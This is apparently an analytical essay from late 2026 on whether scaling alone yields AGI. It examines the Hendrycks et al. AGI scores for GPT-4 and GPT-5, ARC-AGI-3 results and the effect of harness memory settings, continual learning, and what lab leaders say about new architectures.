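*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both versatility and proficiency. It scores AI systems out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten areas meant to cover the whole range of human cognitive abilities. The areas come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from about a century of test results.

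| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge** | 8 | 9 |
| **Reading and writing** | 6 | 10 |
| **Mathematics** | 4 | 10 |
| **On-the-spot reasoning** | 0 | 7 |
| **Working memory** | 2 | 4 |
| **Long-term memory storage** | 0 | 0 |
| **Long-term memory retrieval** | 4 | 4 |
| **Visual processing** | 0 | 4 |
| **Auditory processing** | 0 | 6 |
| **Speed** | 3 | 3 |
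| **Total** | 27 | 57 |

Long-term storage means keeping new information from recent experience, such as a correction a user made last week. Neither model scored any points for it. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and planning, but none for working out an unstated rule from feedback alone. Its working memory was good for text and poor for images.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn about "capability contortions", where developers use a model's strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. Their main example is loading a project's entire history into the model's context window because the model can't remember it. They think this fails for work that builds up over days or weeks, and suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model gains experience.

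The total is a plain average, so a high score in one area can make up for a zero in another, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out. Multiplying the ten scores together and taking the tenth root would give both models zero. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a system with a total of 90 but a zero for storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

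The score also mainly measures breadth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition requires coverage of many areas but not transfer to new conditions. Some tests do combine abilities, such as following a film, which takes vision, hearing and working memory.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used the 2025 figures. Newer models would almost certainly score higher, at least for learning rules from feedback.

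### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, tests that ability directly. It consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games contain no words or numbers. The foundation gave each game to ten people and considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it on their first encounter.

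Playing well requires integration, because a discovery about the rules has to change the player's plan. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how earlier models failed at this. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth it had seen another action apply paint. It never combined these into a plan to rotate the container and then paint the target pattern. In another game, it finished the first level in 37 moves with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept the theory and got stuck on the second level.

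The scoring compares the number of actions the model takes on a level, $a$, with the number a fairly efficient first-time human player needs, $h$. Apart from a cap on very fast play, the score for a completed level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

If a person needs 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 percent and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the score and the first a fifteenth.

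The table gives scores on the semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish.

| Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026)** | Standard | 0.50% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | Standard | 1.5% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | Standard | 7.8% |
| **Claude Opus 5 (July)** | Standard | 30.16% |
| **GPT-6 Astra (September)** | Standard | 62.7% |
| **GPT-6 Astra (September)** | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

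The launch scores come from the April revision of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the highest score was initially 0.37 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The increases up to GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the July result from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both Astra results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

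### What each harness lets a model keep

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish a Pokémon game but scored so badly on ARC-AGI-3. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it traced much of the problem to the benchmark's official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages.

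OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning and replaced older material with a summary instead of just deleting it, a method called compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

The Provider Adapter gives Astra these two features. In the standard harness, Astra has to choose what to carry forward in its visible notes. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 35.2 percent in the standard harness and 96.7 percent in the adapter. There would have been little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the difference probably came mostly from a better record of the game.

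Astra's parameters were the same in both harnesses, so the gap measures how much its success depended on memory outside the network. Whether supplying that memory is fair depends on the purpose of the test. Before the release, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) listed memory among the abilities the games would require, so a harness that manages memory helps with part of what the benchmark was meant to measure.

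But the gap doesn't mean that engineers wrote the solutions into the software. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general settings that any customer can use fair, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. The foundation had already seen a specialised harness transfer poorly. Researchers had built it around a few public games, and with it Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and zero on another.

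The adapter was not enough by itself either. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features when it scored 38.3 percent, and the public games are easier than the semi-private ones on which Astra scored 99.9 percent. A more elaborate harness may compensate for more of a model's weaknesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 completed every level with the team's open-source harness, but the vendor reported this result itself.

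### A steep rise without a clear merger

Astra's score is the best evidence so far for something like a wake-up. To succeed, a model has to explore, work out the rules, infer a goal and plan, and each step depends on the others. The best score on the standard harness rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in about six months. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" and reports that, in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 percent of levels.

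However, the scoring can turn a steady improvement into a steep one. A model must finish each level before it can try the next. Suppose it has the same chance $p$ of understanding each level in a five-level game, and plays as efficiently as a person whenever it does. Its expected score is

$$\frac{p + 2p^2 + 3p^3 + 4p^4 + 5p^5}{15}.$$

The score is about 2 percent when $p$ is 20 percent, 12 percent when $p$ is 50, 46 percent when $p$ is 80, and 83 percent when $p$ is 95. ARC Prize found that leading models do tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so the real scores may have risen steeply for a similar reason.

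The best score also rose in several steps, with models from two companies. It roughly tripled with Opus 4.8, rose fivefold with GPT-5.6 Sol, almost quadrupled with Opus 5 and then doubled with Astra. If one model's abilities had suddenly merged, most of the gain should have come with that model. The steps are not fully comparable, because the foundation changed its instructions to the models along the way. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the new prompt explicitly invited models to carry information forward, and that retesting six earlier models would have cost about $40,000.

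Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, since the foundation had previewed an early version of the benchmark in summer 2025, according to The Decoder. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt did not mention ARC or the code. The semi-private games were deliberately made different from the public ones, which makes such training less effective but doesn't rule it out.

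If many abilities had combined, Astra should also have improved on most other tests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that on Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra at first scored 61, the same as the model it replaced. It invented fewer facts and did better on long projects, but did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tests, so the tie may not last. But Astra is also close to the existing trend on Epoch's broader index, without the jump expected if many abilities had combined.

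ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most work outside a benchmark.

### Continual learning in late 2026

ARC Prize uses "continual learning" to mean carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next. Astra does this well, but it keeps the lessons in its text and notes. Its network has the same parameters after the game as before, so this is not yet lasting learning.

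A model can retain some lessons by saving notes. It might record that a customer wants prices in euros and read the note a month later. Skills are harder to put into notes. Someone who has played fifty unfamiliar games will probably be quicker with the next one, partly because of habits they could not write down. A model with fixed parameters can reread its notes from fifty games, but it doesn't acquire those habits.

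Test-time training comes closer. Before answering a new puzzle, a system adjusts its parameters using the puzzle's few examples. This method helped systems reach 53.5 percent on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a 2024 competition. In 2025, a team from Nvidia used it with a model of only 4 billion parameters and won with a score of 24 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. But adapting to a single puzzle is much easier than accumulating years of varied experience without losing what was learned before.

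A system must also learn from a reasonable amount of experience. Transformer compares a teenager in Florida, who needs 50 supervised hours of driving for a licence, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has driven more than 200 million miles and many more in simulation. In April 2026 David Silver, who had led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company with no product yet that hopes to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience. Developers still freeze the parameters of commercial language models after training, so continual learning remains the most clearly missing function on the list.

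### What laboratory leaders say about new designs

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the most confident about current methods. In a 2026 interview reported by R&D World, he said he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived and expected it within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities. He is relying on one kind of model for text, speech and images, with small changes for each use. OpenAI cut back its video generator, Sora, partly because Sora used a different line of technology.

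Brockman also described an engineer who could not get OpenAI's models to do difficult systems programming until a new version completed a whole design. He called this progress "slowly, slowly, slowly, all at once". This one engineer's experience could be explained by separate abilities merging, or just as easily by gradual improvement reaching the level the work required.

Sam Altman is betting on a new architecture and has said he would use AI to look for it. Marcus calls the bet a significant retreat, because fourteen months earlier Altman had said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as people usually understand it. But the two statements are compatible, since an existing method might be enough to reach AGI even if there is a better one still to be found.

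Demis Hassabis thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are missing. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures, but Dario Amodei's account of what matters does not include a new architecture. These leaders have money at stake, so their statements are better evidence of what their companies are working on than of what AGI requires. Even so, companies that succeeded through scaling are also funding research on its possible replacement.

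### The verdict on each reading of "scale alone"

If scaling means only more pretraining, it did not supply the missing functions. It improved knowledge and language, and probably made every later stage of training easier. But models learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's models improved for almost three years after GPT-4 while their pretraining loss hardly changed.

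The evidence is much stronger for the any-training reading. Further training produced long reasoning and much of the skill at planning and using tools. Astra's 62.7 percent is the fairest ARC-AGI-3 score for judging this reading, although even the standard harness runs the game, calls the model repeatedly and carries its notes forward. Long-term memory counts against this reading because the network still relies on external storage for new information.

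This verdict also holds only if OpenAI kept the same kind of network. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but that would still be accurate if OpenAI had also changed the network's design.

On the outside-software reading, scaling has supplied almost everything on the list except continual learning, and Astra's 99.9 percent counts in full. But this reading no longer distinguishes scaling from system design. If an engineer adds a memory and the score rises by 37 points, believers in scale and believers in added parts can both cite the result as evidence.

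### Supplied by engineers or made possible by learning

Those who think integration must be designed can point to the engineers' decisions about whether Astra's reasoning would carry over from one move to the next, what would replace old material when space ran out, and which tools the model could use. Builders of cognitive architectures have long argued that a mind needs somewhere to store the results of one step for use in the next. The same network did much worse with the standard harness, which kept less of this material.

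People who think a general learner is enough can reply that the additions were small and contained no knowledge of the games. In Soar, a shared memory is useful only if the agent has rules that match its contents, and Astra supplied the equivalent of those rules itself. It invented a compact notation for each game, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. In PRO-LONG, a third harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a set of programs that nobody had designed for it. The first navigated a maze with guards, and later ones handled combat, predicted the guards' patrols and checked predictions against what had happened.

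Astra's notation also complicates the case for symbols. Astra used explicit symbols and rules, as Marcus says a mind must, but it wrote them as text and needed no symbolic component. Marcus could reply that, at least in PRO-LONG, a program running on an ordinary computer is such a component.

The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol gives more support to the view that the missing functions were learned. If retained reasoning and compaction had supplied most of the integration, GPT-5.6 Sol should have done nearly as well with them as Astra did. A stricter test would run Opus 4.6 on the semi-private games with the same general features. A score near Astra's would mean that the engineers' additions had supplied most of the integration, while a score near zero would mean that they help only a network that has already learned to use them.
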